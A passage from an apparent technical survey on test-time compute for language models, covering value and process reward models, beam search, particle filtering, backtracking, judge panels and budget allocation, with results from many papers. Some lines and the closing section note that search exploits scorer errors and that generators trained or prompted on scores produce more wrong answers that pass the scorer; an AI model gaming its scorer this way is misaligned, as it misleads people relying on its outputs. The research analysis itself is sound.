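A value model, one of two common kinds of scorer, estimates the probability that the generator will reach the right answer if it continues from a given point. Researchers train it much as Cobbe and colleagues trained their scorer, by teaching it to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer was right. If 100 training solutions share the same opening and 30 of them reach the right answer, the prediction with the smallest squared error for that opening is 0.3.

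A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained one on about 800,000 human-labelled steps. Math-Shepherd, a later dataset, replaced the human labels with automatic ones, marking a step as good if a model could reach the right answer from it. Those labels depend on whether a model can finish the solution, so a process reward model trained on them is partly a value model. The difference between correctness and value matters when every step so far is correct but the approach leads nowhere, so the value is low.

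Beam search would always solve a solvable problem if the values were exact, answers were either right or wrong, and the search considered every possible next step. This is because the value of a partial solution is the average value of its continuations, weighted by how likely the generator is to write each, so at least one continuation has a value at least as high as the partial solution's.

When answers vary in quality, beam search can miss the best one even if it scores each partial solution by its exact expected reward. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct a problem where one opening guarantees a small reward and another offers a small chance of the full reward. In a 20-step version, the first opening always earns 1/512, and the second earns 1 with probability 1/1,024. The first has twice the expected reward, so beam search discards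 the second unless it keeps more than 512 partial solutions.

### How errors compound

Suppose each cut has a 95% chance of keeping a correct path. A correct path then has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving ten cuts and a 21% chance of surviving 30. To survive ten cuts 95% of the time, it would need a 99.5% chance at each.

If the search discards every correct path, scoring the finished answers cannot recover one. Independent sampling never discards an attempt midway, so its coverage keeps rising with more attempts.

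The 60% figure assumes that the cuts fail independently. If the scorer loses the correct path on the same 5% of problems every time, the search still succeeds on the other 95%, however many cuts it makes. A wider beam also helps if it keeps several correct paths, since the search fails only when it has cut them all.

### The early case for guided search

Lightman and colleagues gave strong evidence that scoring individual steps helps. Their process reward model chose among up to 1,860 finished solutions per problem and solved 78% of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. But they used the step scores only to rank complete solutions, so a low step score never stopped the generator from finishing an attempt.

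Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested step scores during search. On MATH, beam search beat best-of-N when the budget was small, but its advantage disappeared as the budget grew. It helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, more search tended to exploit the scorer's errors, and no method made much progress on the hardest. By choosing a method to suit each problem's difficulty, they could match best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation.

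### When guided search falls behind repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared the coverage of beam search with that of independent sampling. The study used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators on GsM8K and MATH, and guided the search with either a value model or a process reward model. The sample size was the number of complete solutions each method produced.

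Guided search started ahead of repeated sampling but improved more slowly as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K with a process reward model, its coverage was over 20% higher with one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and about 5% lower at 32. On MATH with a value model, repeated sampling took the lead at four solutions and was about 20% ahead at 32.

The table shows how much higher or lower guided search's coverage was on MATH, whose problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. The generator was DeepSeekMath.

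| Scorer and sample size | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6% | +23.0% | +21.3% | +17.7% | +7.0% |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1% | −6.0% | −15.6% | −19.3% | −23.9% |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5% | +18.9% | +12.1% | +13.5% | +2.5% |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6% | −24.4% | −42.5% | −43.8% | −37.8% |

At 32 solutions, guided search generally did worst on the harder problems, where a more efficient search would be most useful. When the researchers left level 5 problems out of the training data, the value model's deficit on them grew from 23.9% to 32.8%.

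Guided search also used more computation in this comparison. It generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, so producing 32 complete solutions meant generating roughly eight times as much text as 32 independent attempts. The extra candidates may explain some of its early lead.

To find out why the search failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs with a value model, a beam width of 8 and 64 candidates per round. They had the generator complete each partial solution several times, 4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called the partial solution valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, the generator produced valid partial solutions but the search discarded them all at some step. In the rest, the generator produced none at some step. The search most often lost the valid partial solutions when they were a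 small share of the candidates.

Generating more candidates per round, with the width fixed at 8, left coverage level or reduced it. The candidates included valid paths for more problems, but the scorer ranked those paths too low to be kept.

Coverage favors repeated sampling because it doesn't measure the difficulty of picking the right answer. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the submitted answer, which may partly explain why they found a larger benefit on harder problems. But *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) also measured accuracy and found that tree search did no better than best-of-N, despite using more compute. The process reward model became less reliable as solutions grew longer, and the tree search method with the best average rank used only the scores of finished solutions.

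Results on open-ended tasks are mixed too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model scored the potential of partial responses from 0 to 100. Larger search budgets improved results in every setting. Beam search usually beat writing a single response directly, but it did worse with a small Llama model on science questions.

### Why a wider beam can favor lucky errors

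Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, argue that a wider beam can do harm even if the scorer's errors are purely random. They consider n candidates, of which one is right and the rest are wrong. The right one is better by an amount Δ, and every score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The search takes the highest score, and with many wrong candidates, at least one is likely to have been lucky. The best wrong candidate's score exceeds its true quality by about

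σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

The right candidate gets no such bonus on average, because there is only one of it. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

In their version of beam search, a width of k produces k² candidates per round, so the largest useful width is the square root of n, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Useful number of candidates | Useful width |
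|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

A modest improvement in the scorer therefore permits a much wider search. The formula gives the number of candidates at which the highest score among the wrong ones equals the right one's score on average. Search can still beat a random choice beyond that number. If Δ equals σ, four candidates exceed the formula's limit, but when one of the four is right, the highest-scoring candidate is right 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

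The result also depends on the pool containing only one right candidate, whatever its size, so a wider search adds only wrong ones. Yano and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N shows that, with this kind of noise, accuracy would keep rising if the share of right candidates stayed the same. Dalal and colleagues treat their assumption as a worst case and the width their formula gives as a cautious minimum.

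They tested widths of 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. The scorer was either a process reward model or perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that generated it and requires no extra training. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
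|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The contrast shows that whether a wider beam helps depends on the scorer. It does not test the formula, because the researchers did not measure Δ or σ. The two declines with perplexity may be partly chance, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points. If the declines are real, random noise cannot fully explain them, because choosing by a noisy but unbiased score is never worse than choosing at random. Perplexity would have to favor wrong paths on some questions, perhaps because those paths are more fluent.

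The gains with the process reward model came from generating 16 candidates per round and were measured against a single attempt, not 16 complete ones, so they don't contradict Yu and colleagues. They also don't show where a wider beam would start to make results worse, because a single run on one subject at width 4 already took about a week on one graphics processor.

Guiding a search by the generator's own probabilities has theoretical support. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that as solutions get longer, the number of samples beam search needs can grow far more slowly than existing guarantees for best-of-N require. Their version of beam search ignores rarely sampled tokens, which could otherwise displace the right one. They also construct a case where the right token has a 1% chance at each step and ordinary beam search,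 which lacks this filter, loses the right answer at least half the time, even with 625 samples per step.

The proof assumes that, at every length, the opening of the right answer is more probable than any other opening. He and colleagues show that without this assumption a beam of width 1 can lose the right answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it takes. The flat or falling results with perplexity suggest that the assumption often fails in practice.

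### Cutting less strictly

Giving lower-scoring paths a chance of surviving can limit the damage. Instead of keeping the top eight paths, Yu and colleagues chose paths at random, with higher scores favored. This raised the chance of keeping a valid path by 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points on MATH, and by up to 11.8 points when the test problems were at a level absent from training. On MATH, the best setting was the most random one they tried. If scores run from 0 to 1, that setting makes the best possible candidate only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as the worst. An almost random choice therefore kept a valid path more often than the value model's top eight did, possibly because the top eight tend to resemble one another. The researchers measured only these individual cuts, not the final accuracy.

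They also tried finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result. This worked best when they ignored the score of the partial solution, but the gain on MATH was only 1.7 points. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) keeps the step scores but treats them as uncertain, and chooses paths that still look good if the scores are somewhat wrong.

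Particle filtering is a more systematic way of making random cuts. It extends a fixed number of partial solutions by one step, then randomly draws the next set from them, with probabilities that depend on the change in each one's score. A promising solution can be drawn several times, and a weak one may still survive. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both particle filtering and best-of-N 100 times on each MATH-500 problem, with 32 solutions per run. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems.

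Golowich and colleagues' theory predicts that the method works better when the scores are closer to the true values. On ten MATH-500 problems, though, making the scores more extreme often raised accuracy even as it moved them further from the true values by the theory's measure. The researchers suspect that more extreme scores remove more wrong paths. Some correct paths are lost too, but the search needs only one right answer, whereas in the theory it must reproduce the generator's full range of right answers.

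They also prove a limit for methods that never use later scores to revise earlier choices. Even if every score is within a constant factor of the truth, the number of partial solutions such a method keeps must grow with the length of the solution.

### Going back a step

A search that can undo its steps can recover from some mistakes. Rohatgi and colleagues show why this matters with strings of the letters a, b and c, where every string without a c is correct. Suppose the scorer overrates partial strings that end in a by 10%. A method that only moves forward, choosing each letter at random in proportion to the generator's probability and the score, picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 10,000 letters, that gives about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many. In this example, the small errors distort the mix of correct strings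 but don't produce incorrect ones.

In another of their examples, the score lags one step behind. It doesn't help in choosing the next step, but it does show whether the previous one was a mistake. By then, a search that only moves forward cannot undo that step.

Their algorithm, VGB, can use the delayed information because it sometimes deletes the latest step. It wanders at random through the tree of partial solutions, with these weights for each move:

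- adding a step = the generator's probability of writing it × the estimated value of the longer solution
- deleting the latest step = the estimated value of the current solution

Suppose the current solution has an estimated value of 0.2 and two equally likely next steps. If the steps lead to values of 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 0.15 and 0.05, and VGB goes back half the time. If they lead to values of 0.06 and 0.02, their weights are 0.03 and 0.01, and VGB goes back 83% of the time.

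This also keeps small errors from accumulating. If the scorer gives a partial solution twice the value it should, the weights for moving into it and backing out of it both double. Over a long walk these effects cancel, so how often VGB visits one finished solution compared with another depends only on the generator's probabilities and the scores of the finished solutions.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB can come as close as desired to the generator's own distribution of correct answers. The proof assumes that every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and that an exact check is available for finished answers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of moves in one walk grows with the square of the solution's length. A walk may end on an unfinished solution and have to restart, so the total number of moves grows with the cube of the length.

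The exact check is a strong requirement. VGB removes the effect of errors in scoring partial solutions, but a final scorer that accepts wrong answers would still limit accuracy. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for cases where the final scores are also inexact and the errors are small only on average. VGB then gives most of the target's answers a probability not too far below the correct one, but the proof allows the number of moves to grow with the fifth power of the length.

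The experiments covered small tasks, including completing sequences of brackets, writing test cases for a short Python function and writing sentences without the letter "e", but not mathematical reasoning. On the bracket task, no setting of the other methods beat VGB in both accuracy and variety. On the Python task, VGB and the forward-only method both produced only valid test cases, but the lengths of VGB's test cases were closer to the correct distribution, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods were about equally accurate on the types of object in the test cases. VGB generally took more computation. The researchers also stopped it at the first finished solution to save time, which can bias the results in a way that the proof does not cover.

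Azarmehr and colleagues tested a different form of backtracking with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24. Their search could return to any earlier partial solution, strongly favoring those the model rated as promising. It solved 81 of 100 puzzles, compared with 74 for an earlier tree search, and used about 20% fewer tokens. For their search, a puzzle counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded, which is reasonable here because simple arithmetic can check the answer.

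They also prove that backtracking cannot overcome every kind of scoring error. Their scorer estimates how many steps remain to a solution. If its errors are random and independent each time, the search can average them out and still finish efficiently. But if the errors are fixed and as misleading as possible, the search may need exponentially many steps, even when every estimate is within a small percentage of the truth. This is consistent with the guarantee for VGB, which concerns estimates of the chance of success, because a small percentage error in distance can mean a large error in that chance. If each step succeeds half the time, a 10% error in a distance of 100 steps changes the chance by a factor of about 1,000.

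## Asking the scorer again, adding judges and dividing the budget

A pipeline can use computation to check candidates as well as to draw them. It can ask one judge several times about each candidate, or ask several judges, and accept the candidate if most verdicts are favorable. This improves a scorer quickly if their errors are independent. In the running example, one verdict accepts 90% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones, which gives a precision ceiling of 0.67. A majority of three independent verdicts would accept 97% of right candidates and 0.7% of wrong ones, raising the ceiling to 0.94.

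In practice, verdicts on the same answer are not independent. A judge that accepts a wrong answer once will probably accept it again, and other judges may accept it too.

### When a majority of verdicts helps

Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability of being accepted on a single call. As the number of calls grows, the majority vote almost always accepts candidates whose probability is above one half and rejects those below it. Repeating the call therefore corrects the judge's occasional mistakes, but not those it makes more than half the time.

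Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time, and a judge accepts each right answer with probability 0.9. Half of the wrong answers are convincing, and the judge accepts each of those with probability 0.7. It never accepts the other half.

| Verdicts per candidate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
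| 9 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Using nine verdicts instead of one takes nine times as much compute and lowers the ceiling. Nearly all of the right answers pass, but so do 90% of the convincing wrong ones, up from 70%.

Iyengar proves the exact condition. A majority of k verdicts lowers the ceiling if and only if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances:

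(wrong answers accepted with k) / (wrong answers accepted with 1) > (right answers accepted with k) / (right answers accepted with 1)

In the example, nine verdicts multiply false acceptances by 1.29 and true acceptances by 1.11. More false acceptances do not always lower the ceiling. Iyengar gives a case where the generator is right 40% of the time and unlimited verdicts raise the false positive rate from 0.47 to 0.60. They also raise the true positive rate from 0.6 to 1, so the ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53.

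The result also depends on using a majority. If the pipeline in the table required all nine verdicts to be favorable, it would accept 39% of right answers and only 2% of wrong ones, and the ceiling would be 0.83. The NVIDIA system's requirement of 16 perfect grades is a similar rule. The search would take longer, because the pipeline would need about 11 candidates on average to get an acceptance, compared with about two when it asks once. It would also still accept a wrong answer that the judge approves every time.

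### Eight judges on two benchmarks

Iyengar tested the condition with the eight judges described earlier, again on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the pipeline used either the result of one call or the majority result of nine.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
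| Average precision ceiling | unchanged at 0.72 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Success with 64 candidates | almost unchanged | + 4.8 points |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. The extra calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the effects on different problems nearly cancelled out, and the success rate never changed by more than 0.3 points. The extra calls therefore did little good or harm, not counting their cost.

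On GPQA, nine calls to the scorer raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions. The gain was 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grows with the number of candidates because a short search often ends without accepting any of them, while a long search is limited mainly by the ceiling.

When given the judges' average error rates, the success formula predicted that this gain would be 10.0 points with 64 candidates, about twice the real figure. The prediction was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. A forecast that kept each question's own candidates and verdicts together predicted 4.6 points.

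### How many independent votes a panel contains

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether using models from different companies solves the problem of shared errors. It used nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

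Kohli measured the overlap with the earlier formula for the effective number of attempts, replacing attempts with judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives the nine judges an effective number of 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. A unanimous verdict is also much weaker evidence than it appears, because the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items on which all nine judges agreed, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

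Claude and Gemini, which came from different companies, were the most similar pair of judges, with a correlation of 0.60. Having the judges write out their reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved accuracy in six of nine cases.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But the effective number was also 2.0 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers where the better one is already known. There the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%. (A developer would need labelled examples to find out which judge is best.)

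Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. Which voting method worked better depended on whether most of the judges shared an error or only a smaller group did. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the method on examples with trusted labels.

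### Weighting weak scorers

A panel may do better if its more accurate scorers get more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines 33 openly available reward models and judges. The best and worst of these scorers differed in quality by up to 37.5 percentage points on the same task.

Finding good weights is easy with plenty of labelled answers. Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the generator is right. It converts every score to a yes or a no, drops the least informative scorers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree with one another.

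Suppose half of the candidates are right. Two equally good scorers each accept half of the candidates, and both accept the same candidate 34% of the time. Two coin tosses would agree on a yes only 25% of the time. If the scorers' errors are independent, the extra agreement must come from the truth, which both are tracking. With true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the two observations give

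0.5t + 0.5f = 0.5

0.5t² + 0.5f² = 0.34

If the scorers are better than chance, the only solution is t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Weaver solves a larger version of these equations, with separate rates for each scorer. It then combines the votes using Bayes' rule, so a yes vote multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by t/f, and a no vote multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f).

Weighting matters most when scorers disagree. Suppose a strong scorer has the rates in the running example, and a weak one accepts 60% of right candidates and 40% of wrong ones. With p = 0.1, a candidate that only the strong scorer accepts has a 57% chance of being right, compared with 2% for a candidate that only the weak scorer accepts. An unweighted vote would treat the two candidates as equal.

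Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. MMLU Pro contains exam questions from many academic subjects. The averages also include a fourth benchmark of college-level questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 78.0 | 42.9 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
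| Majority voting on answers | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

The unweighted average of ten reward models barely improved on a single attempt, even though those models led a standard ranking. Weaver closed more than four fifths of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage.

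Kohli found that weighting the judges hardly helped. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. The results are compatible, because weights can help only if some scorers are much better than others, and Kohli's judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%.

Weaver's weak point is that it assumes the scorers' errors are independent. If two reward models both favor long answers, they will agree more often than they would by chance, and this agreement will raise the equations' estimates of their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional scorer helped less, which they attribute partly to biases that the scorers share on hard questions. They also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they grouped the questions by the share of candidates that were right, which a user with new problems would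 not know.

Weaver's advantage also did not carry over to every test. Iyengar submitted the candidate with the highest Weaver score and got 86% to 93% on MATH-500, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method got only about 43%, while a single judge call got 46% to 49%. Iyengar used more GPQA questions and an older generator than Saad-Falcon and colleagues did, so their results are not directly comparable. The difference is still a good reason to test a combined scorer on each new subject.

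Running 33 scorers on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined score. On held-out questions, this model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added only 0.6% to the compute used to generate the candidates.

### Repeating a grade and comparing candidates

Averaging repeated grades from one model has the same limit as repeating its verdicts. Kwok and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, one successful and one failed, and counted how often the successful attempt got the higher grade. Averaging 16 grades raised that share from 74.7% to 77.5%. If the random errors in the grades were independent, averaging would have cut them to a quarter of their original size. The small improvement suggests that the model made most of the remaining mistakes consistently.

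Asking the scorer several different questions improved its accuracy about as much as repeating the same one. Kwok and colleagues split correctness into three criteria: whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs contained errors. Using any one criterion, the scorer ranked 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs correctly. Averaging the three raised this to 78.3%.

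A single grade calculated by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the model's probabilities, was about as accurate as 16 whole-number grades. Repetition helps whole-number grades partly by breaking ties, which fell from 27% of pairs to 5.5%.

A judge that sees two candidates together can look for the difference between them, but comparing every pair becomes expensive. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, and with three criteria and eight repetitions, each comparison takes 24 calls. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of pairs with a short tournament:

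1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbors, so that each appears once in first position and once in second. This cancels the judge's preference for one position.
2. Choose the few candidates with the best results as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. Submit the candidate with the best average result.

With 20 candidates and three pivots, this takes 74 comparisons.

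A larger pool can make checking easier because it gives the judge more solutions to compare. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) prompts the judge to go through a solution sentence by sentence, quote each one and perhaps compare it with a sentence that does the same thing in another solution. If two solutions get different values for the same quantity, at least one is wrong, and the judge can recheck the step where they differ. This helps offset the usual danger of a large pool, that it contains more convincing wrong answers. However, comparison cannot reveal a mistake that all the solutions share.

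Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that drawing more candidates helped when the scorer was good. As they increased the number to 1,024 per question, Weaver's accuracy moved closer to coverage, while majority voting's accuracy soon levelled off.

Drawing candidates from several models gives the scorer more variety, but the benefit can be small. Kwok and colleagues took one patch from each of three models for every problem in SWE-bench Verified. At least one of the three patches was correct on 84.4% of the problems. The scorer picked a correct patch on 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best single model.

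### What a written-out check costs

Many judges reason in writing before they give a verdict, and this can take more tokens than solving the problem. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) measured both for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Solving a MATH problem took an average of 574 tokens, while checking the solution took 4,431, nearly eight times as many.

They found that a different kind of check that uses less compute could help more than a larger judge. The small model first turns the calculations in a solution into a program, which takes about 611 tokens. The pipeline runs the program and discards the solution if its results don't match the program's. The judge scores only the remaining solutions. On MATH-500, a 1-billion-parameter judge with this filter did better than an 8-billion-parameter judge without it.

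The filter helps because running a program doesn't repeat the judge's arithmetic mistakes. But the same small model writes the program, so both checks can miss a misreading of the problem. The filter did not help with geometry or the hardest problems. Kang and colleagues also note that it cannot restore a correct solution it has discarded.

Montgomery and colleagues compared their small reward model with Heimdall, a scorer with 32 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. The table gives the average computing resources needed to handle 32 candidates for one AIME 2025 problem, with time given for a single graphics processor.

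| Task | Computation relative to generation | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the 32 candidates | 1 | 1,434 |
| Scoring them with the small reward model | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| Checking each twice with Heimdall | about 3.1 | 3,424 |

Both pipelines also used the number of candidates that reached each answer. Given the same total time, the small reward model did better up to about 22 minutes per problem, because nearly all of its time went into drawing candidates. Its largest reported advantage was 15.3 percentage points, at about 14 minutes. With larger budgets, extra candidates added little and the reasoning scorer did better. Measured in computation, the reasoning scorer took the lead at roughly the amount needed to draw 35 candidates and score them with the small reward model.

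*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), an earlier paper that Montgomery and colleagues also cite, counted the computation used for checking. It found that methods that write out their checks needed up to eight times as much computation as majority voting to match its accuracy. Even with 128 times as much, they were only slightly more accurate.

### Dividing a fixed budget for one problem

The best way to divide a budget between candidates and verdicts depends on its size. Suppose each candidate and each verdict takes one call, and the generator and scorer are those in the running example. A budget of 40 calls then covers 20 candidates with one verdict each, or 10 with three verdicts each. The table gives the success rate for one verdict and for a majority of three.

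| Budget in calls | One verdict | Three, independent errors | Three, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

With a small budget, the main difficulty is finding a correct candidate, so it is better to score each candidate once and use the rest of the budget to draw more. A large budget already provides plenty of candidates, and the scorer then limits accuracy, so additional independent verdicts become worthwhile. Extra verdicts don't help at any budget if they always repeat the first.

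*When To Solve, When To Verify* concludes that the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution should both grow as powers of the budget, with an exponent 1.5 to 2 times as large for solutions. In the version that Iyengar uses, the exponents are 0.57 for solutions and 0.39 for checks. A budget ten times as large would therefore mean about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

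Iyengar compared a planner based on SPLIT, the forecasting method described earlier, with an adaptation of this rule and several simpler rules. The planner forecasts the success rate of each possible plan and chooses the best one within the budget. Iyengar then measured how far each chosen plan fell short of the best plan in hindsight on new problems. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points when the eight judges were the scorers and a verdict used as much of the budget as a candidate.

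| Plan | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rule adapted from *When To Solve, When To Verify* | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one verdict | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine verdicts | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Extra verdicts were useless on MATH-500, so almost any plan that avoided them did well. They helped on GPQA, but nine per candidate left too little budget for drawing candidates. The original rule was for a single generator with one kind of scorer, so the results show that it does not transfer to every setting, but not that it was wrong in its original one.

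The planner also had to choose among generators of different sizes. On MATH with a simulated scorer, it fell 0.54 points short of the best plan, while a rule of always using the strongest model fell 12.35 points short. Most of the rule's loss came from budgets too small for even one attempt by the larger model. At a budget of four units, the planner drew three candidates from a small Llama model and solved 36% of the problems, while the rule produced no answers. A developer would be unlikely to follow the rule at such a budget, so the average overstates how much it would lose in practice. On CodeContests with real tests, the difference between the planner and the rule was too small to rule out chance.

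SPLIT chose good plans even though its forecasts were inaccurate. On MATH, its largest error in predicting a plan's success averaged 11.1 points, but the errors were similar for all plans, so they had little effect on which plan ranked first.

The assumption that errors are independent led to worse choices, for generators as well as judges. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Dividing the attempts between them added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent.

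On SWE-bench Verified, the right strictness depended on the number of attempts. With one patch per problem, filtering by a judge's score lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the planner used no filter. It used a lenient threshold with two patches and a stricter one with four or more. Its choices fell 0.33 points short of the best choices in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short.

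The running example shows the same pattern. With one attempt, the scorer lowers the success rate from 10% to 9%. With two attempts, it raises the rate to 17%, because the pipeline can reject the first candidate and still accept the second.

### Sharing one budget across many problems

Once an accept-or-reject scorer accepts a candidate, more attempts at the same problem cannot raise the chance of success, which already equals the scorer's precision. The pipeline can therefore stop and use the rest of the budget elsewhere. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first acceptance saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no change in the success rate.

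Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate slightly, from 15.3% to 16.0% at the largest budget. A more elaborate method also used each rejection to update its estimates of which problem and generator were most promising. Its success rate was on average 0.56 percentage points higher than the fixed plan's, and about equal to that of the best fixed plan in hindsight. The gains were small because the generators never solved most of the problems, and the public tests seldom accepted a wrong program.

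*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) studies how to order the attempts when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard. Its method, Reset-and-Discard, makes one attempt at each problem, drops the problems whose answers the scorer accepts, and repeats with the rest. Staying with each problem until it is solved can instead use up the whole budget on one very hard problem.

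Taking turns works because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. In the earlier mixture, half of the problems have a success rate of 50% and half have a rate of 1%, so an attempt at a new problem succeeds 25.5% of the time. After five rejected attempts, the problem is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and the next attempt has only a 2.6% chance of success.

Meir and colleagues prove that, for problems of unequal difficulty, taking turns between problems gives more correct, accepted answers per attempt than any other schedule of independent attempts. They assume an unlimited supply of problems, so every attempt can go to a new one. The result holds even if the scorer makes mistakes, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

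In their experiments, a small Llama model solved 81% of GSM8K problems in the first round. With the same number of attempts, staying with each problem until it was solved yielded only 34%. On SWE-bench Lite, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same number of problems. These comparisons make the method look better than it would in practice, because most developers would already limit the attempts at each problem. Iyengar's fixed plan has such a limit, which is one reason the gains over it were much smaller.

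A pipeline can do better than taking turns if it has some information about difficulty, such as a related model's past results, which Bae used.

The proof by Meir and colleagues counts correct answers but does not penalize wrong ones. If wrong submissions cause harm, it may be better to leave the saved budget unused. After many rounds, the remaining problems are mostly hard, so the candidates the scorer accepts are less likely to be correct.

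## When the generator adapts to the scorer

The formulas for repeated sampling assume a fixed generator. When developers train a model on the scores, or a search puts earlier candidates and their scores into the model's prompts, wrong answers that pass the scorer can become more common.

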